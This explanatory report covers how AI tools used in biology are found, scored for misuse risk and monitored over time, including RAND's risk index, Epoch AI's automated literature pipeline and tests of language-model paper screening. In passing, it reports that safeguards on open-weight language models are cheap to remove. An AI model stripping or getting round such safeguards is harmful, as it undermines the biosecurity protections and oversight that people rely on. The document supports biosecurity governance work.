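# Automated Monitoring and Risk Scoring of AI Tools in the Life Sciences

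## What does recurrent risk monitoring track, and why repeat it?

Recurrent risk monitoring of AI tools in the life sciences means repeatedly searching for such tools, at set intervals or whenever something relevant comes out, and assessing how much each one could help a person cause biological harm. Biologists use these tools to design proteins, predict the effects of mutations and plan experiments. Research groups in dozens of countries build them, often on modest budgets, and a small panel of experts cannot read about all of them as they appear. Some researchers therefore want software to find and sort new tools, help score them, and warn policymakers when something changes. Parts of such a system exist, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to run a complete one.

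### What the monitoring covers

A biological tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, for a specialised task. The best-known example, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A chemist might use that shape to see where a drug could attach. The category has no firm boundary. John Halstead's essay *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published around 2024, also counts platforms that automate laboratory experiments as biological tools.

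A frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time. Developers don't build these models specifically for biology, but the models are quickly acquiring abilities such as literature synthesis and the interpretation of experimental data, according to *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of biological skill. A doctoral student uses literature synthesis when asking a chatbot to summarise forty papers on soil bacteria.

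The monitoring also covers agents, which are language models with added software that lets them plan, keep notes and run other programs. In a hypothetical case, a user might ask why a laundry enzyme fails in hot water, and an agent could pick a structure predictor, prepare the input file, run the predictor and explain the output in plain English. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, tested seven agents in June 2026 on choosing and operating biological tools. Agents are tracked separately because a language model and a biological tool together may do things that testing each alone would not reveal. This possibility is the central concern of *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

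All of these systems are dual-use, meaning the same ability can be used for good or harm. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, hopes that the chatbots, agents and biological tools whose misuse her team studies will also speed up drug discovery and lead to new cures. A model that predicts whether a virus could escape a vaccine is useful to the people who update the vaccine, but it would also be useful to someone who wanted the vaccine to fail.

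Monitoring therefore has to track misuse-relevant capability, which is anything a tool can do that could help a person cause biological harm, whatever its developer intended. Halstead noticed that the European Union's AI Act based its list of high-risk systems on intended use. Since no developer intends a biological tool for weapons, he thought these tools would probably fall outside the list. He also thinks that most biological tools present limited risk, so a large part of monitoring is telling the few worrying ones from the many harmless ones.

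To do that consistently, assessors need a rubric, a written set of criteria that describes what earns each score. A hypothetical rubric for access might give 1 to a tool that only its developers can run, 2 to one that outside researchers can apply to use, 3 to one that anyone can use through a website and 4 to one that anyone can download. Two assessors working separately would then have a fair chance of giving a tool the same score. In a neighbouring field, the review of experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) similarly recommends that US federal agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that experts and AI reviewers could both apply.

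Policy documents also use "monitoring" to mean watching what users ask of one deployed model and what it gives them. RAND (2026) uses the term this way when it lists real-time monitoring of AI model use among nine interventions against AI-enabled biological attack. A company does this kind of monitoring with its own logs, examining conversations, accounts and the programs its agents call. Recurrent risk monitoring examines the field tool by tool, mostly from published papers and code. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction, saying that AI developers are not in a position to monitor the wider field of biological tools but can watch how their own agents interact with those tools. Neither activity can replace the other. Once somebody downloads a tool and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no logs of its use, and outsiders must rely mostly on the public record.

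### Why a single assessment goes out of date

The obvious reason to repeat risk monitoring is that new tools keep coming out. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a RAND Europe project in which experts scored 57 advanced tools by hand, and reports that most of them had been released in the 18 months before the research. An equally careful assessment 18 months earlier would have missed most of these tools. Because the project looked for state-of-the-art tools, which tend to be recent in any fast-moving field, the figure is good evidence of turnover among the most advanced tools but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

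A trend only becomes visible when someone repeats the same search with the same rules. Comparing surveys from different groups does not work well as a substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools, *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a dataset of 480, and the search behind Zakaria's 57 turned up 1,131. These numbers should not be read as growth, because the surveys presumably differ in what they count as a tool and where they looked.

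A tool can also become riskier without any change to its code. Suppose a developer at first lets only approved researchers use a tool, then a year later posts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) online. The capability is the same, but many more people have it, because anyone with the weights can run the model without permission. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, accounts for this by setting a risk tier based on misuse-relevant capability, access and possible consequences, and calls the tier "a function of context". By that reasoning, a score could also fall. If the companies that make synthetic DNA screened their orders more thoroughly, the same tool would be less useful to an attacker.

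Zakaria stresses that nobody can recall a tool once its weights are openly released. Guerra, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), adds that developers can no longer enforce safety controls and that anyone can customise the model. Her team found that safeguards on open-weight language models were easy and cheap to remove. Few biological tools have safeguards at all. The survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found them in only 3% of 375 tools.

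Customising usually means fine-tuning, which is training a finished model a little further on new data. A laboratory might fine-tune a general protein model for plant enzymes, creating a derived model that no assessor has examined. Some developers leave certain data out of training as a safety measure, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that later fine-tuning may partly restore what this filtering removed. An earlier assessment that gave the tool credit for the filtering would then understate the risk. The Forum gives no figure for how often this happens.

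Agents can change the risk a tool poses even when the tool itself stays the same. Many advanced biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one for the task, work at a command line, prepare inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. Halstead, writing around 2024, judged that novices were unlikely to manage this and that general-purpose AI was not yet mature enough to guide them through it, though he expected that this could change. By July 2026 the Forum could cite evaluations in which agents already performed the first steps of selecting and operating tools. These steps are far short of completed laboratory work, and the evaluations do not show that a novice can now do harm. However, an assessor who judged in 2024 that only experts could use a tool should reassess it, even if its developer has not changed it since.

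A developer may make a tool's weights public, a laboratory may fine-tune it, or a company may ship a better agent, all without publishing a paper about the tool. A monitoring system that searched only for new publications would catch new releases but miss many of these changes, so it also has to reassess tools it has already scored.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives a more political reason for repeating the monitoring. Its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* observes that policymakers often respond to an AI risk only after a single release or demonstration surprises them. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses pushed cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda. Regular assessment might give governments some warning before the biological equivalent. However, the Mythos case shows only that they were unprepared,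 and it is a guess that monitoring would have prepared them.

Repeating the monitoring means redoing a large amount of reading that will mostly turn up nothing alarming. This workload is the argument for automating part of the reading, more than any belief that machines judge better than experts.

### GovAI's proposal for governments

Halstead proposed that governments themselves carry out recurring risk assessments of the whole domain. (GovAI published Halstead's essay but notes that such posts give their authors' views.) A government would first list potentially dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk a tool with each one would create. It would then review the published literature from industry and academia to see how far the tools already released appear to have those capabilities.

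Halstead's case rests largely on the shortcomings of other methods. For language models, training computation predicts capability fairly well, so a regulator can set a threshold and concentrate on the few models above it. Biological tools are more varied, and Halstead doubts that computation tracks their risk nearly as closely. Self-regulation also looks weak because these tools come from many research groups in many jurisdictions, most of which share a strong norm of open release. The leading language models, by contrast, come from a handful of companies that could in principle agree on common rules. Direct testing, in which experts try to make a system produce something dangerous, carries more risk for biological tools. Experts testing a chatbot mostly check whether it repeats what specialists already know, but those testing a biological tool might create new dangerous knowledge and could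 need a hazardous experiment to check it. Reading what others have already published avoids this, though how well it substitutes for testing is disputed.

A government's response would depend on what the assessments found. Halstead's options range from assessing particular tools more thoroughly, to funding research on safeguards and issuing voluntary guidance for developers, to introducing new regulation. At its strictest, he can imagine regulation requiring developers to get approval before they publish an especially high-risk tool. He does not specify how often the assessments should recur or which agency should run them.

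Halstead credits the idea of working from the literature to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which in 2024 also urged the UK government to fund research on safeguards for biological tools and to write guidelines for their developers. Neither the EU nor the UK seems to have adopted the full proposal since. The closest match is the Joint Research Centre's study of August 2026, a public body's review of 480 models, but it concentrates on capabilities, infrastructure needs and readiness for use, and its summary doesn't commit the Centre to repeating it. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in backing. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the lab's first tasks as earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, and mentions no recurring review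 of tools. Some government may be doing this work quietly. Halstead advised against sharing the results in public, so a government that followed his advice closely would publish little evidence of it.

### The Risk Index Observatory

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* presents the most complete design for automated monitoring. It describes a continuously updated platform that would extend the index of 57 tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience scored by hand. RAND argues that existing assessments, including its own, are mostly static and give policymakers few structured, up-to-date measures.

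Suppose a university group posts a paper and code for a model that predicts which mutations make an industrial enzyme withstand heat. Under the plan, RIO's automated web search would detect the tool in close to real time. A language model specialised in the domain would then read the technical description and do a preliminary risk screening. This triage decides which tools experts examine and in what order, and the enzyme model would probably rank near the bottom.

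A tool that passed triage would get a systematic assessment of its capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. The results would feed dashboards showing which tools, sectors and geographic clusters deserve closer attention, with summaries for the public and more detail for trusted government users. Decision-makers would receive an early alert if a worrying capability turned up. RAND calls the triage "semi-automated", and the design keeps experts involved. It does not specify who, if anyone, would recheck the tools that the language model ranked low, so a dangerous tool that triage misjudged might never reach an expert.

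The plan also includes a "RIO calculator" for developers. The enzyme group could enter its model's characteristics and release plans, perhaps before posting anything, and receive a calibrated risk estimate and pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND states explicitly that the result would not be a safety certificate. The calculator would also rely on developers to describe their own work accurately.

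Almost all of this is still a plan. In January 2026, Zakaria presented RIO as something that "will establish" a repeatable mechanism, with the automation and the calculator among its intended parts. Although a 1 June 2026 listing on RAND's *terrorism risk management* topic page calls RIO "a continuously updated, automation-assisted platform", the project page in late August still had RAND "developing" the observatory and described nearly every function in the future tense. The automated search was to come "eventually", which suggests that the first working version may depend on people to find the tools. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch. RAND may well have prototypes in house, but the only finished work outsiders can examine is the earlier index, which experts scored by hand.

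## How did experts first score biological tools by hand?

RIO would extend the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Webster and colleagues published in 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to Zakaria, the Index aimed to survey state-of-the-art tools and develop a structured method for assessing them that others could repeat.

The assessors judged each tool by what it could do and how easily someone could get a working copy. They could not simply reuse the safety tests that companies run on chatbots, because a typical biological tool has no conversation in which to refuse a request. Zakaria points out that the rules for language models concern things like content filters and whether a model refuses a harmful request. With a biological tool, a researcher enters a protein sequence and gets back a shape or a list of variants, which might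 help a vaccine developer or an attacker.

The experts worked in six steps. They defined categories of tool, searched for tools in each, shortened the list, described the state of the field, scored the remaining tools and combined each tool's scores into one rating.

### From eight categories to 57 tools

The eight categories sort tools by the task they perform. The uses in the right-hand column are illustrations of ordinary, legitimate work.

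| Category | An ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Improving the harmless viruses that carry a working gene into a patient's cells |
| Protein engineering | Making a laundry enzyme that works in cold water |
| Small biomolecule design | Proposing molecules that might become drugs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Planning changes to yeast so that it produces a medicine |
| Pathogen property prediction | Forecasting whether a new flu strain will weaken this year's vaccine |
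| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Choosing which part of a virus a vaccine should contain |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Working out which farm animals a disease could infect |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Running hundreds of growth tests on a laboratory robot |

Some of these categories are plainly sensitive, while others look mundane. Software that schedules robot experiments doesn't itself involve pathogens, but it could speed up whatever project it is used for. Fixing the categories first also made the searchers search all eight, when they might otherwise have found mostly the better-known protein design tools.

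Zakaria warns that the boundaries between specialised tools, broad biological models and general-purpose AI are blurring, and that rigid categories miss risks that arise when capabilities combine. For example, a hypothetical model trained on the DNA of thousands of species might be useful in four of the eight categories. If assessors filed it under protein engineering, they could easily check it for the dangers typical of that category and overlook the rest.

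The search found 1,131 tools, and the assessors shortlisted 57 of them, about one in twenty. Shortlisting made scoring by hand more manageable. If an expert needed half a day to read a tool's paper, look at its code and agree on scores with a colleague, scoring all 1,131 tools would take more than two working years, while scoring 57 would take about six weeks.

How the assessors chose the shortlist matters a good deal, because they gave tools left off it no score rather than a low one. They looked for state-of-the-art tools, but the most advanced tool isn't always the most worrying. An older tool that performs slightly worse but has a website and a clear manual might be more useful to a novice than the latest model, and a shortlist of frontier tools would tend to omit it.

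### Two scores and a composite

Some of the assessors' work described the field as a whole more than it judged individual tools. They recorded when tools were released and where their developers were based, considered the potential for change, and did what Zakaria calls risk chain mapping. A risk chain is the series of stages a person must complete to cause harm, from first plan to final act. Mapping a tool means identifying which of those stages it could help with.

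The mapping helps prevent the common mistake of treating help with one stage as help with the whole process. A tool may make a design task ten times faster but do nothing for the laboratory work that follows. If the laboratory work stops most people, faster design changes little, and a more modest tool that helps with the hardest stage could matter more.

The assessors then scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities, and on its maturity and availability. Maturity and availability mean, roughly, that the tool works dependably outside the group that built it and that other people can get it.

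Two invented tools show why neither score is enough alone. One has an alarming capability, but it runs only on its developer's own server and fails on most inputs it has not seen before. The other is polished, popular and free to download, but it only predicts how fast bread dough rises. Neither needs urgent attention from a government, but a tool with the capability of the first and the polish of the second would. The composite rating is meant to identify such tools, though readers cannot tell from it which of the two scores produced the result.

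### What the 13 Red ratings mean

RAND reports that 13 of the 57 tools scored Red, meaning high concern, and 15 scored Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 fell into a third group. Zakaria labels the same three groups "recommended action" (23% of the tools), "consider action" (26%) and "no immediate action required" (51%), and these percentages match RAND's counts.

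Several of the Red tools had functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the published Index does not name the finalists.

A Red rating is a reason to look harder at a tool. Zakaria presents the scoring as a way to help choose which tools should get a deeper assessment, such as an interactive one, in which evaluators operate the tool themselves. The hand-scored Index was therefore a kind of triage, done by experts on a list that other experts had already shortened. Closer testing might show that a Red tool is much less useful than its developers' paper suggests, or that one of the 29 is much more useful.

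The 23% figure is the share of Red tools among 57 that the assessors picked for being advanced, so it is weak evidence about biological tools in general. The 13 Red tools are just over 1% of all 1,131 tools in the search, but that isn't the true share either, because nobody scored the other 1,074 and some of them might have come out Red. The rate among those unscored tools is probably lower than 23%, given how the assessors chose the finalists, but the Index doesn't show how much lower.

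The percentage is also sensitive to single decisions. With 57 tools, moving one from Amber to Red raises the Red share by almost two percentage points. If a second assessment found 26%, the difference could come from rating two borderline tools differently, with no change in the field.

Zakaria puts the share of Red tools that are open source at over 60%. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23% of the top tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Both figures almost certainly mean that eight of the 13 Red tools were open source, since eight out of 13 is 61.5%.

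The eight open tools of high concern are a serious finding because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. They are weaker evidence that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open, because availability was part of the score. If easier access raised a tool's rating, as the criterion's name suggests, open tools were more likely to be rated Red. Testing whether developers release the most capable tools more freely than others would require comparing openness with the capability score alone across all 57 tools.

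### RAND's two-part scoring tool

In February 2026, RAND published a different scheme, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. One part rates how severe the consequences of a biological modification would be, and the other rates how much skill an actor, whether one person or a well-funded group, would need to make it.

The two-part scheme covers much less than the Index, because the paper's subtitle limits it to the use of AI to modify "select viral capabilities". An assessor could use the Index to rate a model for making industrial enzymes heat-resistant, under protein engineering, but could not rate it with the two-part scheme because the model has no bearing on viruses.

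The bigger difference is that assessors rate a tool under the Index, while under the two-part scheme they rate something a person might do with AI. The second approach is close to how reviewers judge proposed experiments. RAND's list includes a 2025 report in that tradition, which proposes a tool for assessing dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research with legitimate aims whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. A reviewer of such research can ask how bad the outcome of a particular experiment might be and who could achieve it. The 2026 scheme uses much the same questions for AI-assisted design.

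Availability and skill are separate matters, though they often go together because a mature tool with a good manual is both easier to get and easier to use. Anyone with an internet connection can download the source code of a weather model, but hardly anyone could produce a forecast with it. Conversely, a company might let only approved customers use its software, yet make it so simple that any of them could learn it in an afternoon.

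### One invented tool under both schemes

Courier is a hypothetical gene therapy tool that suggests changes to a harmless carrier virus so that more of the treatment reaches a patient's muscles. The university group that built it has maintained it for two years, written a thorough manual and posted the weights for anyone to download. The ratings below are guesses at how reasonable assessors might score it.

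Assessors using the Index would file Courier under viral vector design. They might give it a middling score for capability if they decided that a determined user could adapt it to harmful viruses but would get only limited help from it. It would score near the top on maturity and availability. Its composite rating would probably be Amber, though a stricter panel might rate it Red.

An assessor using the two-part scheme would start with a particular modification that somebody might attempt with Courier's help. Suppose the assessor judges that its consequences would be severe. In the second part, the assessor considers who could carry it out. Very few people could, because they would have to rework the model for a purpose it was not built for, tell its few good suggestions from its many bad ones, and then do laboratory work that takes years to learn.

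Officials who see an Amber rating driven mostly by open access are likely to focus on how the university released the tool. With the two-part result, they are more likely to focus on the small number of people with the right training, and on anything that might increase that number.

Restricting access would also affect the schemes differently. If the university had kept the weights private and vetted every user, Courier's availability score would be much lower and its Index rating might drop out of Amber. The two-part result would not change, because the modification would be just as severe and just as difficult for anyone with access.

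Suppose that Courier is open, as before, and a company releases an agent that can operate it from instructions in plain English. Courier's availability score was already near the top, so it can rise only a little. An assessor of skill, however, would have to lower the requirement for the computer work and leave the requirement for the laboratory work unchanged. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally once somebody connects a tool to general-purpose AI, which is somewhat hard to capture in an index that rates tools one at a time. The two-part scheme can account for this more easily, since an assessor can ask what an actor needs when an agent does part of the work.

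The Index is easier to apply to large numbers of tools. Courier gets one rating under the Index but might need several under the two-part scheme, one for each modification of concern, and someone would then have to decide whether the worst or the most likely one should count. That would be manageable for a dozen tools but not for a thousand. A sensible monitoring programme would probably use something like the Index to rank all the tools, then apply the two-part scheme to the few high-ranking ones that involve viruses. No organisation appears to have combined the two methods in this way.

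### Which steps could a machine repeat?

In its plan for RIO, RAND already assumes that software can take over the search and a first screening. The steps of the Index suggest which of the remaining tasks software might also do and which might still need experts.

The clerical steps are the easiest to automate. A program can run the same search every month, remove duplicates, record release dates, look up the developers' institutions and check whether a download link still works. It can also apply the rule that turns two scores into a composite the same way every time. People first have to decide how to treat unclear cases, such as which country to assign to a tool with authors in three countries, or whether a tool counts as open if its code is public but its weights are not. Once they write those decisions down, experts don't need to make them again.

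Choosing the categories and the shortlist is harder to automate, because both choices depend on a judgment about what would be dangerous. A program could rank the 1,131 tools by performance or citations, but that ranking, like any shortlist of frontier tools, would miss older tools that are easy to use.

The capability score needs the most judgement. Developers describe what they built a tool for, and a paper about keeping vaccines up to date will not usually explain how an attacker might use the same predictions. An assessor has to work that out from knowledge of biology. Mapping a tool to the risk chain and rating the skill an actor needs also require that knowledge, along with a sense of which stages are hard in practice. Much laboratory skill is never written down. For example, an experienced technician can tell that a culture has gone wrong from visual signs that a written protocol doesn't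 describe. A person or language model scoring tools only from papers could therefore easily underestimate the difficulty.

One problem with expert judgement is that it can depend on who is asked. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) set out a method for judging how maturing technologies affect biosecurity, which they describe as transparent and repeatable. The method relies on expert opinion, and they recommend that later studies consult a broader variety of experts. This is sensible because a virologist and a machine-learning engineer may have different concerns about the same tool. The virologist may know that the change it predicts rarely survives in a living cell, while the engineer may know that next year's version will be far more accurate.

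In 2025, RAND published a study of a related question, the theoretical limits of AI-enabled pathogen design, using a more formal procedure called the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This keeps the most senior person from swaying the others by speaking first. It also shows how much the experts still disagree at the end, which would be useful to know about any score near the line between Amber and Red.

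Zakaria's second aim was a method that others could repeat. A second panel could test this fairly directly by making and scoring its own shortlist from the same 1,131 tools, without seeing the first panel's results. If the two panels chose mostly the same tools but disagreed about their capabilities, the rubric would need clearer wording. If they chose different tools, rewording the rubric would not help, because the disagreement would have started at the shortlisting stage. In either case, it would help if each panel had recorded its reasons along with its scores. A later assessor who finds only the word "Amber" can't tell whether a new rating reflects a change in the tool or a change of panel.

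RAND could also use the 57 hand-scored tools to test automated scoring, by having a language model score them from the same documents and comparing its ratings with the experts'. This would be a useful but narrow first test. Only 13 of the tools were rated Red, so missing three of them instead of two would raise the model's miss rate for Red tools from 15% to 23%. All 57 are also advanced tools that had already been shortlisted. An automated system would mostly score the ordinary tools that the experts set aside, which have no expert scores for comparison.

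## How can software find new tools as they are published?

Experts ran the search for the Global Risk Index themselves, and RAND has not yet publicly shown the web search planned for RIO. The closest working example of automated search is a pipeline from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models. In April 2026, Epoch published a database of 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, using language models to do most of the reading.

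### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

Epoch began by searching three collections of scientific papers. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are free indexes that cover most fields, and ChemRxiv holds chemistry preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Epoch searched Semantic Scholar using a set of keywords for each category of tool. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied the initial keywords, which Epoch adjusted to find more papers. On OpenAlex, Epoch also searched by concept, which can find a paper on the right subject even if it uses unexpected words. The three searches produced about 34,000 candidate papers. Epoch's staff manually added the prominent models they already knew about, so the automated search was mainly needed to find lesser-known ones.

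GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then read each title and abstract and answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" to whether the paper described the training of a relevant model. Both the "Yes" and "Maybe" papers went on to the next stage, because Epoch judged that missing a relevant paper at this point would be worse than reading some extra ones. For example, an abstract that describes "a computational framework for studying antibodies" may not make clear whether the group trained a new model or only used somebody else's. If GPT-5-mini wrongly answers "No", nobody opens the paper again, whereas a wrong "Maybe" only gives a machine one more paper to read.

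Epoch's software automatically downloaded the full text of most papers from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv. It failed to get 643 papers. Staff downloaded 478 of these by hand, and Epoch excluded the other 165, which were available only by individual purchase. A language model read the collected papers and rejected those that didn't describe a relevant model. Epoch doesn't report how many papers each filter removed.

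Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, then filled in the database from the remaining papers. It recorded each model's name, category, size, training data and availability, and whether the developers had fine-tuned it from an earlier model. It looked for safeguards and assigned categories in separate passes. Epoch told it to quote a short passage from the paper to support almost every value, and to leave a field blank if the paper did not give the information.

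The quotations make errors much easier to spot. For example, if the database wrongly lists a tool's code as public, a checker can see from the quotation that the authors only promised to release it later, without searching the whole paper. A simple program could also check whether the quoted words appear in the PDF, which would catch any that the language model had invented, though Epoch doesn't mention running one.

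Quotations don't help catch facts that the language model overlooked, because a blank field has no quotation to check. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 downloadable language models on each stage of a literature review and found that they overlooked a lot. The models gave the right publication year 97% of the time, but their answers about a paper's computational approach overlapped with the human ones by only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even the strongest models recovered only a quarter of the limitations that human readers had marked. Results were better in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, where a system called otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on which facts the model has to find, and most of Epoch's fields are fairly clear-cut.

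People checked a small part of Epoch's results. A researcher verified or corrected every field for the 72 models that Epoch designated as notable, for example because their papers had more than 100 citations or had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Staff also checked each entry that reported a safeguard. The other 1,124 entries have otherwise had only AI-assisted annotation.

Epoch gives no recall, precision or error rate for any stage of the pipeline. (Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant.) It revised its extraction prompts over several runs but doesn't explain how it judged which version was best. Epoch could probably work out a rough error rate from the 72 notable models by counting the fields that its researchers had to correct. That rate might be lower than the pipeline's overall error rate, since well-known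 models tend to have clearer documentation. The safeguard check removes safeguards that the language model reported wrongly, but it doesn't find any that the model missed.

### How well do language models screen papers?

Other researchers have measured similar filters in systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the research on a question. These tests vary a lot in difficulty. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, had GPT-4o-mini pick out randomised trials from a month of papers on diabetes. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, needed papers on a much vaguer subject, what people's gaze means to others. Zabaleta and Lin screened papers about automating literature reviews. Their task is probably the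 closest to Epoch's, because many of the relevant papers describe computational methods.

A further test, in the otto-SR study, covered five medical reviews. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, from 2026, covered four, all published after the language models' training data ended, and tested 515 prompts.

| Test | Records screened | Recall | Precision |
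|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 6,377 | 100% | 19% |
| Zabaleta and Lin, cautious setting | Part of a hand-labelled 2,000 | 100% | 27.5% |
| Zabaleta and Lin, looser setting | Part of a hand-labelled 2,000 | At least 98% | 41% |
| Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in batches | 1,131 | 83% | Roughly 50% |
| 515 prompts, average | Four reviews | 84% | 18.5% |
| otto-SR | 32,357 | 96.7% | Rejected 97.9% of irrelevant papers |

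The precision figures for Tran and for Figalová come from arithmetic on the numbers they report.

Recall was perfect for randomised trials but much lower for the meaning of gaze. Tran's team call identifying randomised trials a relatively simple task, and authors nearly always label them as such. Finding biological tools is probably harder than finding randomised trials but easier than finding papers on the meaning of gaze. Authors usually say that they have trained a model, but deciding whether it belongs in a category such as pathogen property prediction can take some judgement.

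The choice of language model matters too. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, from August 2026, compared three models on five review projects. Two kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every project, while the third kept between 77% and 89%. The wording of the prompt also helps. When Zabaleta and Lin made the model consider explicit reasons for including and excluding each paper, a combined score that favours recall over precision improved by 28.8%. Epoch similarly gave GPT-5-mini examples of papers to reject.

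Human reviewers also miss eligible papers. In Figalová's study, an experienced reviewer and a team of four trained students each found about 82–83% of them, much the same as GPT-5.4. The human reviewers in the otto-SR study found 81.7%. So using a language model for the first reading doesn't necessarily mean missing more papers.

A method with perfect recall in a test can still miss many papers at full scale. Zabaleta and Lin measured 100% recall on a hand-labelled sample of 2,000 records, but only 52 of those were relevant. They then applied the cautious setting to the rest of their 42,981 records and reread a random 500 of the 36,816 that it rejected. Two of the 500 were relevant. At that rate, the rejected records would include about 147 relevant papers. Since they had confirmed 1,819 relevant papers in all, true recall would be nearer 93%. This estimate is uncertain because it is based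 on only two papers. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed papers runs from about 20 to about 530.

Epoch could audit its own rejected papers in the same way. One person spending a minute on each abstract could read 500 in a little over eight hours.

The same filter can give different answers on different days, which is a more awkward problem for recurrent monitoring. Figalová and colleagues ran the same procedure twice with GPT-5.4. Recall was almost the same, but the two runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, and 29 of these were eligible papers that only one run kept. If a monitoring team reran its whole search every month, some tools would appear in its results and disappear again only because the filter's decisions had changed. The team could avoid this by storing every decision and screening only new papers, or by running the filter twice and keeping anything that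 either run kept. The second option would also catch more relevant papers, but it would send more irrelevant ones to the full-text stage.

The number of papers in each request may also affect how many eligible ones a model finds. GPT-5.4 recovered 83% of the eligible papers when given files of about 100 records, but only 67% when given all 1,131 at once. The study wasn't designed to prove that file size caused the difference.

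### What a search of papers misses

GPT-5-mini screened only the papers that Epoch's searches found, so a paper that used none of the expected words might never have reached it. Tran's team found one such case when they compared GPT-4o-mini with a standard keyword filter for randomised trials. The filter missed a trial because the paper used the abbreviation "RCT" instead of a word like "randomised". GPT-4o-mini found the trial because it read every abstract.

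Using a language model to read every abstract is now cheap enough to consider. Tran's team paid about $0.00051 per abstract in March 2025. PubMed, the main index of medical research, had about 179,000 records for September 2024, so screening the whole month at that price would have cost about $91. Dealing with all the false positives would be harder. As a compromise, the team suggests using broad keywords to find papers on the topic and a language model to screen them, which is roughly how Epoch's pipeline works. Epoch's listed keywords are all in English, so it may also have missed tools whose developers described them only in another language.

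The 165 papers that Epoch didn't buy are a small gap, but their absence makes groups that post preprints more likely to appear in the database than groups that publish only in subscription journals. Buying the missing papers would be a fairly easy fix, costing $6,600 at a hypothetical $40 each.

Models that companies develop in-house are harder to find. Epoch acknowledges that it has limited insight into this work at biotech and pharmaceutical companies. A drug company might train a model on its own laboratory results and publish nothing about it. Such a model is less of a concern while outsiders cannot use it, but if the company later released it or somebody stole it, a monitoring system would have no earlier record of it.

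Some developers release code without writing a paper. A graduate student might post a model's weights and a short manual on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and have hundreds of users within weeks. Epoch used GitHub to help decide which of its models were notable, counting those with more than 1,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark), but it didn't search GitHub for new ones. Its earlier database drew on somewhat more sources. According to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, staff built it mainly from a literature review but also used announcements from leading companies and suggestions from contributors. It held 368 models in June 2025, and Epoch still expected some important ones to be missing.

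A tool can also be in the database but hard to find. At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues used Epoch's data to count protein engineering models from the United States and the United Kingdom. Their list omitted several influential protein models because Epoch had filed them as "general purpose". Epoch records every category a model could reasonably belong to, as well as its main one, so a search across all the categories might have found them.

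The same team noticed that one widely used protein design tool was missing from the data. This may not be a failure of the search, since the new database covers releases since September 2024 and the tool is older. A policymaker who took the database for a full list of the tools in use would still be surprised to find it missing. The team also found that Epoch's general database of AI models contained only the original version of one family of protein tools, while the specialised database had several later versions. They concluded that broad registries undercount specialised tools. One family is not much evidence, but the people who maintain a general registry have less reason to follow every new version of a protein tool.

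Missing details can distort a count, just as missing tools can. The hackathon team started with 361 protein engineering models and assigned a country to 103 of them, including 42 to the US and 11 to the UK. Some of the other 258 probably also came from the US and UK, so the 42 and 11 are best treated as minimums.

### Estimating how many tools were missed

Auditing rejected papers shows which tools the filters missed, but not which ones the search never returned. The number of unreturned tools can be estimated with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For tools, this means running two separate searches and counting how many tools appear in both.

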